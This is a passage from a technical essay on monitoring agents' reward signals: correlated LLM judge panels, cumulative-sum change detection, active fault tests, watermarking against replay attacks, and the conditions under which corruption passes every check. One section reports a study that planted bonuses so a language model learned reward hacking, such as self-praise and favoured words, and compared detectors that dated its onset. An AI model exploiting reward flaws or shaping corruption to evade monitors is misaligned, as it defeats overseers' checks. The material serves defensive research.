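effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even an unlimited panel would have fewer than 2.3.

The number of effective votes measures how well averaging reduces error, so it can't replace the number of sources in the counting rule, which concerns the worst case. The individual verdicts are more informative for detecting and locating faults. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the other 681 pairs, at least one judge disagreed, and the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

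These figures imply that the panel's majority was wrong on 280 pairs, and that at least one judge disagreed with the majority on 251 of them. Disagreement was therefore a fairly sensitive warning, but it also occurred on 430 of the 720 pairs where the majority was right. When the judges disagreed, the vote was a poor guide to which of them were wrong.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and 51% of the mistakes on those pairs were reports of a contradiction that wasn't there, though only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. An agent rewarded by such a panel would receive a consistent false signal on these cases, which would not average out as random noise does.

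Difficult or ambiguous questions explain only part of the dependence. On pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had 2.67 effective votes. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, so human judgements are also correlated, but less than the panel's.

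Choosing models from different developers did not make the models independent. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

More sophisticated voting did not help much either. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. In the main test it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Such methods can rate judges as accurate when they share the same errors. Across all four datasets, the best stable method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its judges were not independent.

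A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on synthetic labels for e-commerce, measured a mean correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, or about 2.6 effective votes, but its panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points in the main test and did worse than its best member on the other three datasets. However, identifying the best member requires knowing the correct answers. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using models from different developers helped more than in Kohli's tests.

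Using one checker repeatedly gives even less independent evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question. By the same formula, the eight verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi note that the question's difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

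Kohli describes the results as a snapshot, and newer models may share fewer errors. But at the correlation measured on RewardBench, doubling the panel from nine judges to 18 would raise the number of effective votes only from 1.99 to 2.12. One more source that was equally accurate but made independent errors would add a full vote, if the average gave it enough weight.

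## Setting the alarm: false alarms, missed faults and delay

A fault signature depends on a threshold, because even healthy sources disagree a little. For the cleaning robot's hourly averages, a 1 g threshold almost never causes a false alarm, because noise gives the average difference between counter and scale a standard deviation of only 0.18 g. But the robot may learn from wrong rewards for an hour before the monitor reacts. A monitor that checks every minute could react sooner, but noise gives a single minute's difference a standard deviation of 1.41 g, so the same threshold would often cause false alarms.

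### Why a fixed threshold disappoints

A common rule is to raise an alarm whenever a residual is more than three standard deviations (3σ) from zero. Gaussian noise exceeds this threshold in 0.27% of readings, which gives about 2,700 false alarms per million steps, or one every 370 steps.

The rule works well for large faults. A 4 g bias in the counter is 2.8σ, so the residual usually crosses the line within a few minutes. A bias of 1σ (1.41 g) takes about 44 minutes to trigger an alarm on average. A bias of 0.2σ (0.28 g) takes about 310 minutes, which is nearly as long as the wait for a false alarm, so an alarm is almost no evidence of such a fault.

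Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but greatly increases the delay. If the designer looks only for readings that are too high and accepts one false alarm per million steps, the threshold is 4.75σ. A bias of 1σ then takes about 11,000 steps to detect, and a bias of 0.2σ takes about 380,000.

The rule is slow because it tests each reading separately. Twenty residuals in a row at 1.5σ would not trigger an alarm, although a healthy sensor would almost never produce such a run.

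### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. This *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, has four steps:

1. Divide the residual by its standard deviation to get x.
2. Calculate a score Z, the logarithm of how much more probable x is with the fault than without it. For Gaussian noise and an upward bias of δ standard deviations, Z = δ(x − δ/2).
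3. Add the score to a running total, but reset the total to zero if it becomes negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold a.

For a bias of 1σ, the score is simply x − 0.5. Six minutes might look like this:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual x | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Score | −0.1 | −1.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
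| Running total W | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

None of these residuals comes near 3σ, but the total is rising. With a healthy sensor, the score averages −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. With a 1σ bias, it averages +0.5, and the total climbs.

The reset matters because the fault may begin late. Without it, 1,000 healthy minutes would take the total to about −500, and a 1σ bias would then need another 1,000 minutes to bring it back to zero. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on testing quantum systems, points out that a test without the reset can avoid false alarms and quickly detect a fault present from the start, yet have an infinite worst-case delay.

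In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such test can be. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the result. Let γ be the mean time between false alarms, and let I be the average score per reading once the fault is present, which measures the information in each sample. When γ is large, the smallest possible worst-case delay is about

log γ / I

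The worst case covers both when the fault begins and the readings before it. Page's test achieves this delay with a = log γ. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's test when its threshold is set to give exactly the chosen γ.

For Gaussian noise, I = δ²/2. One false alarm per million steps means log γ = 13.8, which gives these delays:

| Bias | Information per sample | Delay with the cumulative sum | Delay with a fixed threshold |
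|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.5 | 28 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 0.2σ | 0.02 | 690 steps | 380,000 steps |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, extra protection against false alarms adds little delay. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) describes the same relationship for a detector of changes in radio interference, where false alarms become exponentially rarer as the delay increases linearly. If the robot's designer wanted one false alarm per billion steps, the delay for a 1σ bias would rise only from 28 steps to 41.

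However, a bias one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, so it does more total damage before the alarm. The 1σ bias credits the robot with about 39 g of nonexistent dust, and the 0.2σ bias with about 195 g.

### Faults of unknown size or origin

Page's test requires the designer to choose the bias size δ in advance. If the designer sets δ to 1σ but the real bias is 0.2σ, the score averages −0.3 and the total drifts back towards zero. The test then takes tens of thousands of steps to detect the bias, instead of 690.

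One remedy is to estimate the size of the fault from the readings. The generalised likelihood ratio technique that Chow analysed in 1976 does this for every possible starting time, using the size that best fits the readings since then. Tze Leung Lai later showed that a test can save computation by checking only a window of recent starting times. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that healthy readings from before the fault bias the estimate if the memory of past readings is long, but shortening the memory makes the estimate noisy.

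Isolating a fault also takes time. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a rule of Lai's under which the monitor identifies a fault only when the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for every other fault by the threshold. With only its counter and scale, the robot cannot tell which is faulty, so the monitor never raises an alarm under this rule.

With the motor model as a third source, the agent can isolate a fault, but this takes longer than detecting one. Suppose the counter reads 1 g too high and each source has 1 g of noise. The evidence that something is wrong grows by an average of 1/3 per minute. The hardest alternative to rule out is that the scale reads 0.5 g too low, and the evidence against it grows by an average of only 1/4 per minute. With a threshold of 13.8, detection takes about 41 minutes and isolation about 55.

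### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one training episode in a thousand has a corrupt reward, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of sound episodes. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt reward | 100 | 95 |
| Sound reward | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. An agent that discarded every flagged episode would lose more than ten sound episodes for each corrupt one it removed. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 90% of the alarms real.

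The same arithmetic applies to sensors that report progress in a task. A *reward machine* is a diagram of states that records which parts of a task an agent has completed and determines the agent's reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must learn this diagram from unreliable sensors. It describes each sensor by its *sensitivity*, the probability that the sensor reports an event when it happens, and its *specificity*, the probability that the sensor reports nothing when the event does not happen.

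In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch coffee in an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has really found coffee when the sensor reports it is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

For an event that occurs on only one square, the same calculation gives a 0.48 probability that a report is correct, so a report from this very accurate sensor is more likely to be wrong than right.

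Parac and colleagues avoided having to choose a threshold by letting the agent keep a probability for each state of the reward machine and rewarding it for increases in the probability that the task is complete. They compared this with a simple threshold, using sensors that were right 80% of the time. The agent learned well when it accepted events with a probability above 0.7, but when it required 0.9, it rejected every event and could not learn the task.

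The method treats each reading as independent evidence, even when a repeated reading adds no new information. If the agent stays on the square where its sensor reported coffee and the same reading repeats twice, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. A cumulative-sum test has the same weakness if it treats correlated residuals as independent. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments.

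They also assume that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure. Their results therefore show how to interpret unreliable sensors when the final outcome is reliably known. An agent that suspects its reward sensor may not have that knowledge.

### How learning disturbs the monitor

A learning agent's residuals often change distribution even when its sensor is healthy, which violates an assumption of Lorden's bound. Suppose the robot's reward model learns more slowly than its policy improves, so that rewards average 0.2σ higher than predicted. A cumulative-sum test designed for a 0.2σ bias would then raise an alarm about every 690 steps instead of every million, even though the sensor is working. Comparing the counter with the scale avoids this problem, because the two should agree however well the robot cleans.

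Exploration causes larger errors. The first time the robot cleans behind the sofa, it may collect far more dust than its reward model predicts. The residual looks like a fault, even though the robot is supposed to make discoveries like this.

Parac and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding when an agent should relearn its reward machine. Their agent relearns it when the average mismatch between its beliefs and the known outcomes exceeds a threshold. To avoid reacting to temporary exploration, the agent waits a minimum number of episodes after each change, and it adopts a new reward machine only if that machine fits the examples better. With these safeguards, the choice of threshold generally had little effect on performance.

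The safeguards would not transfer directly to a reward monitor. The monitor misses new faults during a waiting period. After a sensor fault, a reward model that has learned the false readings fits the data better than a correct one, so a test of fit would favour the wrong model.

False alarms can also change what the agent learns. Suppose the robot stops visiting a room after any alarm there, and each visit to a healthy room has a 1% chance of causing one. After 100 visits, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. The robot visits the best rooms most often, so it tends to stop visiting those first. It then gets no more readings from them and cannot discover the mistake. If the alarm misses a fault that makes rewards read too high, the robot keeps going back to that room.

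In an experiment by Parac and colleagues, agents that learned their own reward machine did better than agents with a correct handcrafted one when all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy. With the handcrafted machine, each step had a small chance of falsely indicating that the task was complete, which could end the episode too early. These probabilities added up over an episode, but more slowly with the learned machine.

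### Tests that tolerate a changing baseline

If the designer can limit how far healthy residuals drift, the simplest solution is to build that limit into the test. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* describes a robust cumulative-sum test that handles a class of healthy distributions and a class of faulty ones by using the pair, one from each class, that is hardest to tell apart.

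For example, suppose the mean of a healthy residual can be anywhere between −0.2σ and 0.2σ, and the smallest fault of interest is 1σ. The test then has to distinguish a mean of 0.2σ from a mean of 1σ, a difference of 0.8σ. The information per sample falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and the delay rises from 28 steps to 43. The added delay is modest, but the test can no longer detect a bias of 0.2σ, because a healthy residual may have the same mean.

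*Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (2025) adapts self-normalisation to data whose properties vary gradually. Self-normalisation scales the cumulative sum so that the unknown noise level cancels out, but the standard version generally fails on such data. For reward sensors, a detector that tolerates gradual change could miss faults such as the film of dirt on the robot's lens, which also builds up gradually.

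Other tests require less knowledge of the data. The test in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) doesn't require knowing the healthy distribution or the faulty one. It measures evidence against every distribution that could have stayed constant, and it still controls the average time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) considers unknown distributions over a fixed period, which would suit a training run of known length. These guarantees concern alarms raised when nothing has changed. If the policy changes, an alarm may correctly detect a change even though the sensor is not faulty.

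To separate the two causes, a monitor has to distinguish a change in the situations the agent meets from a change in the rewards it receives in those situations. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, make the corresponding distinction for models that predict a label, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, from input data. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It starts with examples known to be sound and scores each by the size of the prediction error.
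2. For each new example, it calculates the fraction of scores that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
3. It places imaginary bets that the fractions will not be evenly spread. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large profit is evidence of a change.
4. It raises an alarm when the initial stake has grown by a factor c. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, however long the monitor runs.

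A second monitor checks only the inputs for shifts. When it detects one, the main monitor gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. If the cleaning robot used to spend 20% of its time in the workshop and now spends 80% there, old residuals from the workshop count four times as much, and those from other rooms count a quarter as much.

Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on rewards, but it could treat the state and action as the input and the observed reward as the label. The two monitors would then suggest these diagnoses:

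| Main monitor | Input monitor | Diagnosis in *WATCH* | Likely meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Shift detected | Mild shift in inputs | It visits familiar rooms in new proportions |
| Alarm | Shift detected | Inputs too unfamiliar for the monitor to adapt | It has found somewhere new |
| Alarm | No shift | Labels have changed for the same inputs | Its reward sensor has failed in familiar rooms |

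On three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the main monitor took an average of 116, 190 and 173 examples to raise an alarm. A method that tracked failures of the model's prediction intervals took 537, 603 and 803. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms. The main monitor also raised an alarm for severe changes in image brightness but not for mild ones.

The method is therefore promising for a fault that develops while the robot cleans the same rooms as before, but less suited to the household robot's first visit to the shower. The robot's situation and reward both become unusual there, so both monitors react and the method diagnoses an unfamiliar input. It would give the same diagnosis for a real discovery as for the false reward. The guarantee also assumes that the monitor has estimated the shift in inputs correctly, which is harder when the policy keeps changing.

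### Dating the start of reward hacking

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly when a model began to exploit a flaw in its reward, so a monitor's delay is difficult to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding known flaws. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using a larger model as a judge to score its answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing phrase or self-praise.

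The researchers trained the model on the combined score and also recorded the score without the bonus. They tried the four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset using two signals: the average gap between the combined and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common date as the reference. The twelve dates fell within 4 steps in one run but were spread over 142 steps in another. The lowest thresholds required the feature in 15% of the high-scoring answers, so the model had already collected many false rewards by the reference date.

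They then gave the training logs, without the clean scores, to eight detectors. Two were versions of their own Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language-model agent that compares answers from different stages of training. Four used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with different models. The last two were simpler monitors that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one of them also had access to the combined scores.

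The table shows each detector's error in training steps. A minus sign means too early and a plus sign too late. V stands for VerInstruct and H for HealthBench.

| | V, self-praise | V, words | V, format | H, words | H, tone | H, self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 |
| Range of onsets | 478–492 | 115–161 | 301–443 | 91–95 | 68–79 | 460–466 |
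| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | +4 | +16 | +82 | −5 | +7 | −6 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | +11 | +41 | +84 | −15 | +15 | −1 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | +12 | +104 | +40 | +5 | +23 | +14 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | −15 | +102 | +136 | +2 | 0 | −14 |
| Claude Code, Opus | −8 | +35 | −180 | +19 | +22 | −10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | +12 | +34 | +30 | +9 | +33 | −302 |
| Simple monitor | −146 | +53 | −18 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
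| Simple monitor with scores | −188 | +74 | −38 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The best detector's estimates of when the fault began were off by an average of 20 steps, and even its worst estimate, off by 82 steps, fell within the range of plausible onsets. Both simple monitors missed the fault in three of the six runs, and seeing the scores did not help. When the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs, the simple monitors' estimates typically varied by more than 100 steps, compared with about 8 for the best detector.

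Delays of this size matter because, in every run except the one with the format bonus, the exploited behaviour increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. Claude Code made two errors of more than 100 steps in the VerInstruct run with favoured words, which would have allowed most of that increase.

The version of RHDA that used Qwen3.5-397B dated the fault in the HealthBench self-praise run only one step too early, but it wrongly attributed the fault to a fixed format. For someone trying to repair the judge, this would count as detecting the fault but failing to isolate it.

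The detectors also had an advantage over a live monitor, because they could search the complete log and compare early answers with late ones. A live monitor would have to decide without seeing the later answers, and any alarm before reward hacking began would be false. The comparison included only the six runs with reward hacking and left out the two where it never developed, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, we cannot calculate how many of a detector's alarms would be real in ordinary training.

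## Testing the sensor on purpose

The monitors described so far work with whatever data the agent's ordinary behaviour produces. In *active diagnosis*, the system also chooses some of its actions to expose faults. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* by Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) gives the example of a driver tapping the brakes to check them. Engineers call the added action an *auxiliary signal*. According to *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017), the signal's only purpose is to detect faults, and it should disturb the system's useful output as little as possible.

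### Choosing a test

Suppose the cleaning robot's dust counter reads 14 g on a floor where the correct reading is 10 g. The counter could have a constant bias of 4 g, it could read 40% too high, or it could be stuck at 14 g. More time on the same floor won't distinguish these faults. The table shows the expected reading for each fault, ignoring noise, if the robot instead spends a minute on a tray that is either clean and empty or holds 50 g of weighed dust.

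| Test | Healthy | Bias of 4 g | 40% too high | Stuck at 14 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor, 10 g | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Empty tray | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Tray with 50 g | 50 | 54 | 70 | 14 |

With 50 g on the tray, every pair of readings differs by at least 4 g, four times the counter's noise. The empty tray easily exposes a stuck counter but can't distinguish a healthy counter from one that reads 40% too high.

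Kong and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. For each pair of hypotheses m and m′, they predict the next reading and calculate how far apart the predictions are. With a single sensor, this separation is

d(m, m′) = (ŷ_m − ŷ_m′)² / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. The controller then picks the action with the largest geometric mean of d over all pairs. An ordinary average could be large because one pair is far apart, even if another pair coincides. The geometric mean is zero whenever any pair coincides, so this rule rejects the empty tray.

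Choosing the right action can matter more than collecting more data. Kong and colleagues describe a system with two control inputs, where a fault halves the effect of one of them. A controller that only ever uses the other input gets the same data as it would from a healthy system, however long it runs. They also simulated a satellite at Mars with weakened control torques. A monitor that relied on data from ordinary manoeuvres failed in more than 45% of runs, even with long records. Failures fell rapidly when the controller chose inputs that would help diagnose the fault.

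The benefit of active testing depends on how obvious the fault is. In *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025) simulated a mild fault that changed one coefficient of a system from 1 to 0.99. Passive monitoring detected it in 84.2% of 120 runs, after 5.9 steps on average. Their active controller detected it in 99.2%, after 3.9 steps on average. Both methods always detected a severe fault, and the passive one was slightly faster. The active controller also reduces its test signal as the range of models that fit the data narrows, so the disturbance from testing is mostly temporary.

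In both papers, the faults were in the machinery and the sensors worked correctly, which limits what the results imply for rewards. A stronger command makes a weak motor easier to detect, but a sensor with a constant bias adds the same 4 g whatever the robot does. The tray reveals the bias only because someone knows how much dust was on it.

### Learning which tests to make

*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, by Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024), presents a way to train an agent to design the tests. An existing passive detector estimates the fault from the data, and a learned policy chooses control inputs that make those estimates more accurate. The policy doesn't need to know how the detector works, so a designer can use any detector.

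Training takes place in a simulator, where the true fault is known. At each step, the policy's reward is the negative of the expected squared error of the detector's estimate. A separate count goes up by 1 whenever the system strays too far from its target. The learning algorithm maximises the reward while keeping the average total count below a limit.

Zaccaria and colleagues tested FIERL on a simulated system of three connected water tanks with two actuators, each of which could have lost any fraction of its strength. They compared it with a simple controller that added random disturbances to its inputs. Across 10,000 test episodes, the mean squared error was 0.015 with FIERL and 0.039 with the simple controller. FIERL's learned policy tended to make one large change and then several small opposite ones to bring the water levels back. It also coped with faults that changed suddenly, although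 it had trained only on constant ones.

The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. FIERL let the water levels stray outside the tolerance in about 12% of steps, within its limit of 15%, while the simple controller almost never did. Part of the improvement may come from disturbing the tanks more. The researchers also changed the benchmark so that the actuators could push much harder in one direction than the other. They explain that with the original symmetric limits, random disturbances would have been close to optimal. The 15% limit also applies only to the average, so the policy can far exceed it in some situations if it stays well below it in others.

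Other groups have continued to train agents to design test signals. *Reinforcement learning-based active fault diagnosis with tracking performance guaranteed* (2025) addresses the conflict between testing and control in nonlinear systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (Langschwert et al., 2026) uses learned signals to measure a machine's physical constants. Two of the agents learned to send no signal. The preferred agent still had an error of 198% in one constant, compared with 495% for the best conventional signal. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* reports successful hardware experiments with s-FEAST, an active diagnosis algorithm without a learned policy, on a spacecraft simulator and a ground vehicle.

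To apply FIERL to a reward sensor, a designer would need a simulator that includes the true reward and realistic sensor faults. The policy's reward would come from the simulator, so the suspect sensor could not corrupt the policy's training. But the policy would learn to look for the faults the designer had thought of. Zaccaria and colleagues also tested only actuator faults.

### What 50 g of dust can miss

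The test with weighed dust reveals a bias, a scale error or a stuck counter if the fault is large enough and present during the test. A bias of 0.5 g is half the noise in a single reading, so the robot would have to average about 36 tests to detect it at three standard deviations. Drift of 0.1 g per day would be too small to detect at first, but weekly tests would show it within about a month.

A loose connector that fails in 2% of minutes has a 2% chance of failing during any one test, and 100 tests at random times would still have a 13% chance of missing it. If the tray is in the kitchen, no number of tests will reveal that sunlight trips the beam in the hall. If the robot drives normally on the tray, the test also misses the false readings it causes by rocking back and forth. The test can't detect a wrong target either, because a counter that measures dust perfectly will pass every time.

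The test can also fail if the reference amount is wrong. If the robot leaves 4 g on the tray, a counter that reads 4 g too high will show the expected 50 g. Someone therefore has to weigh what remains on the tray, using a scale that was not calibrated against the counter.

The designer should also withhold the reward during the test. Otherwise the robot may learn that the tray, at 50 g per minute, is the most rewarding place in the house.

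### Testing rewards in other settings

One kind of test is to return to a state where the reward is known. The safe states of Everitt and colleagues are not suitable for this, because a correct reading in the laboratory shows nothing about the sensor's errors elsewhere. For calibration, the agent instead needs a state whose true reward it knows but where the sensor may still be wrong. If the error has the same form everywhere,

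R̂ = a Ṙ + b

then two such states are enough to find a and b. For example, if the counter reads 5 g on the empty tray and 65 g with 50 g of dust, b is 5 and a is 1.2, and the robot can correct all its other readings. For a program that grades answers, the equivalent would be to submit some answers already known to be right and others known to be wrong. But a CRMDP allows a different error in every state, so calibration in the kitchen need not apply in the shower.

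The agent can also repeat an action under different conditions. If the robot collects equal portions of dust in the hall at noon and at night, and the readings differ by much more than the noise, something about the conditions affects the counter. Nobody needs to know the true amount of dust, only that the portions are equal. The test can't reveal an error that is the same at noon and at night.

The third option is to pay for a careful human evaluation. This is expensive, so the agent should buy it where the answer could most improve its decisions. In the earlier example of ten rooms with observed rewards from 0.1 to 1.0, at most two rooms were corrupt, and the agent could lose 0.9 per step forever. Suppose it can now buy reliable evaluations:

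1. It asks about the room that shows 1.0. If the reading is correct, no room can be better, so it stays there.
2. If the reading is false, at most one other room is corrupt. The agent asks about the room that shows 0.9.
3. If that reading is correct, the agent stays there. Another room could still be worth 1.0, but the loss is at most 0.1.
4. If that reading is also false, the agent has found both corrupt rooms and knows their true rewards. The other eight readings must be correct, so it can choose the best room.

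Two evaluations therefore reduce the worst possible loss from 0.9 to 0.1. If the agent instead asked about the room that shows 0.5 and learned that reading was correct, it would still not know whether to trust the reading of 1.0. The calculation assumes that the supervisor's evaluations reach the agent uncorrupted. Everitt and colleagues warn that sensory errors can corrupt them, so the agent should receive them in a safe state if possible.

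### Secret signals against replayed data

Security engineers use active tests against deliberate tampering. In a *replay attack*, an attacker records a plant's sensor data during normal operation and later feeds the recording to the monitor while damaging the plant. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) links interest in such attacks to Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iranian uranium enrichment facilities. If the plant was running steadily, the recording has the same average and noise as normal live data, so it can pass ordinary checks.

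A *physical watermark* can expose an attacker who replays recorded sensor readings. The operator adds small random changes to the control inputs and checks whether the readings respond to them. The recording contains responses to old changes, and an attacker who doesn't know the new ones can't edit it to match.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, calculate how much each reading reveals. For a single sensor, let s be the variance that the watermark causes in the readings, divided by their variance without it. The average evidence of a replay per reading is then

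s − ½ log(1 + s)

Suppose a software error makes the dust counter repeat last week's readings. The robot randomly varies its speed, so the dust it collects per minute has a standard deviation of 1 g, the same as the counter's noise. Then s is 1 and each reading provides 0.65 units of evidence. With one false alarm per million minutes, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 21 minutes. If the variance of the watermark were one tenth as large, the delay would be about 260 minutes.

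In Liu and colleagues' model, a watermark reduces the plant's performance in proportion to the watermark's variance, so the operator sets a limit on the loss and looks for the watermark that best reveals an attack within that limit. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) instead limit how often the operator uses a watermark. Under the best policy, the operator starts testing when the probability of an attack rises above one threshold and raises the alarm when it rises above a second, higher one.

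### Why a secret signal may not help

A theorem in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), seems to contradict this. They compare *dynamic* monitors, which passively check readings against the system's equations over time, with *active* monitors, which also add a test signal w. Their attacker knows the equations and the system's complete state at every moment, but not w. They prove that if an attack exists that no dynamic monitor can detect, this attacker can also design one that no active monitor can detect.

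The proof uses the fact that the effects of different inputs on a linear system add up. If the starting state is x₁ + x₂, the attack is u and the test signal is w, the output is

y(x₁ + x₂, u, w) = y(x₁, u, 0) + y(x₂, 0, w)

An undetectable attack makes the first term look like the output of a healthy system that started in a different state. The second term, the response to the test, is the same with or without the attack, so it cancels when the monitor compares the two explanations.

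Suppose someone scatters 50 g of dust on an ordinary floor and the dust counter's reading rises from 14 g to 64 g. A healthy counter would show this on a floor that yields 14 g, but so would a counter with a 4 g bias on a floor that yields 10 g, so the test doesn't reveal the bias. The clean tray does, because it holds no other dust. If a counter read 40% too high, its reading would rise by 70 g, so the extra dust exposes that fault on any floor.

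The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about the attack. A replay attack replaces the live reading, which removes the response to the test, while the attacks in the theorem are added to the live reading and leave that response in place. A replay can also be written as an added signal, the old reading minus the live one, but this signal contains the live response to w with a minus sign. It therefore depends on w, unlike the attacks in the proof. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay attacks "are not worst-case attacks".

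The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the system exactly and can alter any part of it. Some defences try to remove these advantages. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes adding parameters that the attacker does not know and that change fast enough to make the system difficult to learn. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) considers attackers who control the sensors but not the actuators. It reports that, for certain linear systems, watermarks can ensure that only attacks with zero average power stay hidden. Without such restrictions on the attacker, an algebraic property of the system determines whether an undetectable attack exists, and a test signal does not change that property.

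Accidental reward faults are rarely as well designed as the attacks in the theorem, so active tests can still find many of them. The tests can fail when the agent causes the fault, because a watermark works only if whatever corrupts the reading cannot respond to it. A robot that has learned to rock back and forth may stop doing so on the tray simply because it learned the habit on carpets. The designer could hide the test by scattering weighed dust on ordinary carpet at random times, but the unknown amount of dust already there would again make a constant bias undetectable, unless someone first cleaned that patch with another machine.

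## Corruption that agrees with every check

A weighed sample of dust can expose a faulty counter because someone knows what a working counter would show. Without such a reference, a monitor can only look for readings that no working system would produce, and some corrupt readings pass that check.

### The undetectability condition

Pasqualetti and colleagues state this limit exactly. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x₀ and the corruption is u. The corruption is undetectable if and only if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

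y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

at every time t. The left side is the corrupt system, and the right side is a healthy system that started in some other state. The monitor receives the same readings from both, so it can't raise an alarm for one without raising it for the other.

The agent in the No Free Lunch theorem can't detect any corruption, because an accurate sensor in some other world could have produced the same observed rewards.

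Several readings of related quantities give a monitor more to work with. Suppose first that it compares only readings taken at the same moment. In a healthy system without noise, the readings are y = Cx, where x is the hidden state. A fault adds an error f. Each residual is a row of weights w with wC = 0, so

wy = wCx + wf = wf

If the error has the form f = Cz for some z, then wf = wCz = 0 for every such w, and all the residuals are zero. The readings are C(x + z), the same as those of a healthy system in state x + z. Any other error makes at least one residual nonzero.

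For the cleaning robot, x is the dust rate and C is a column of three ones, because the counter, the scale and the motor model should all report that rate. An error of (4, 4, 4) therefore passes every check, but an error of (4, 4, 0) does not, because the motor model then differs from the other two by 4 g.

When readings are noisy, errors can go undetected without matching exactly. Errors of 4, 4.3 and 3.8 g differ by at most 0.5 g, well below the noise in a single minute's comparison. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends the point to nonlinear sensors. If readings are close enough to a set that a healthy system could produce, the size of the residual can't reliably distinguish them from normal readings.

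### Why dynamics make agreement harder

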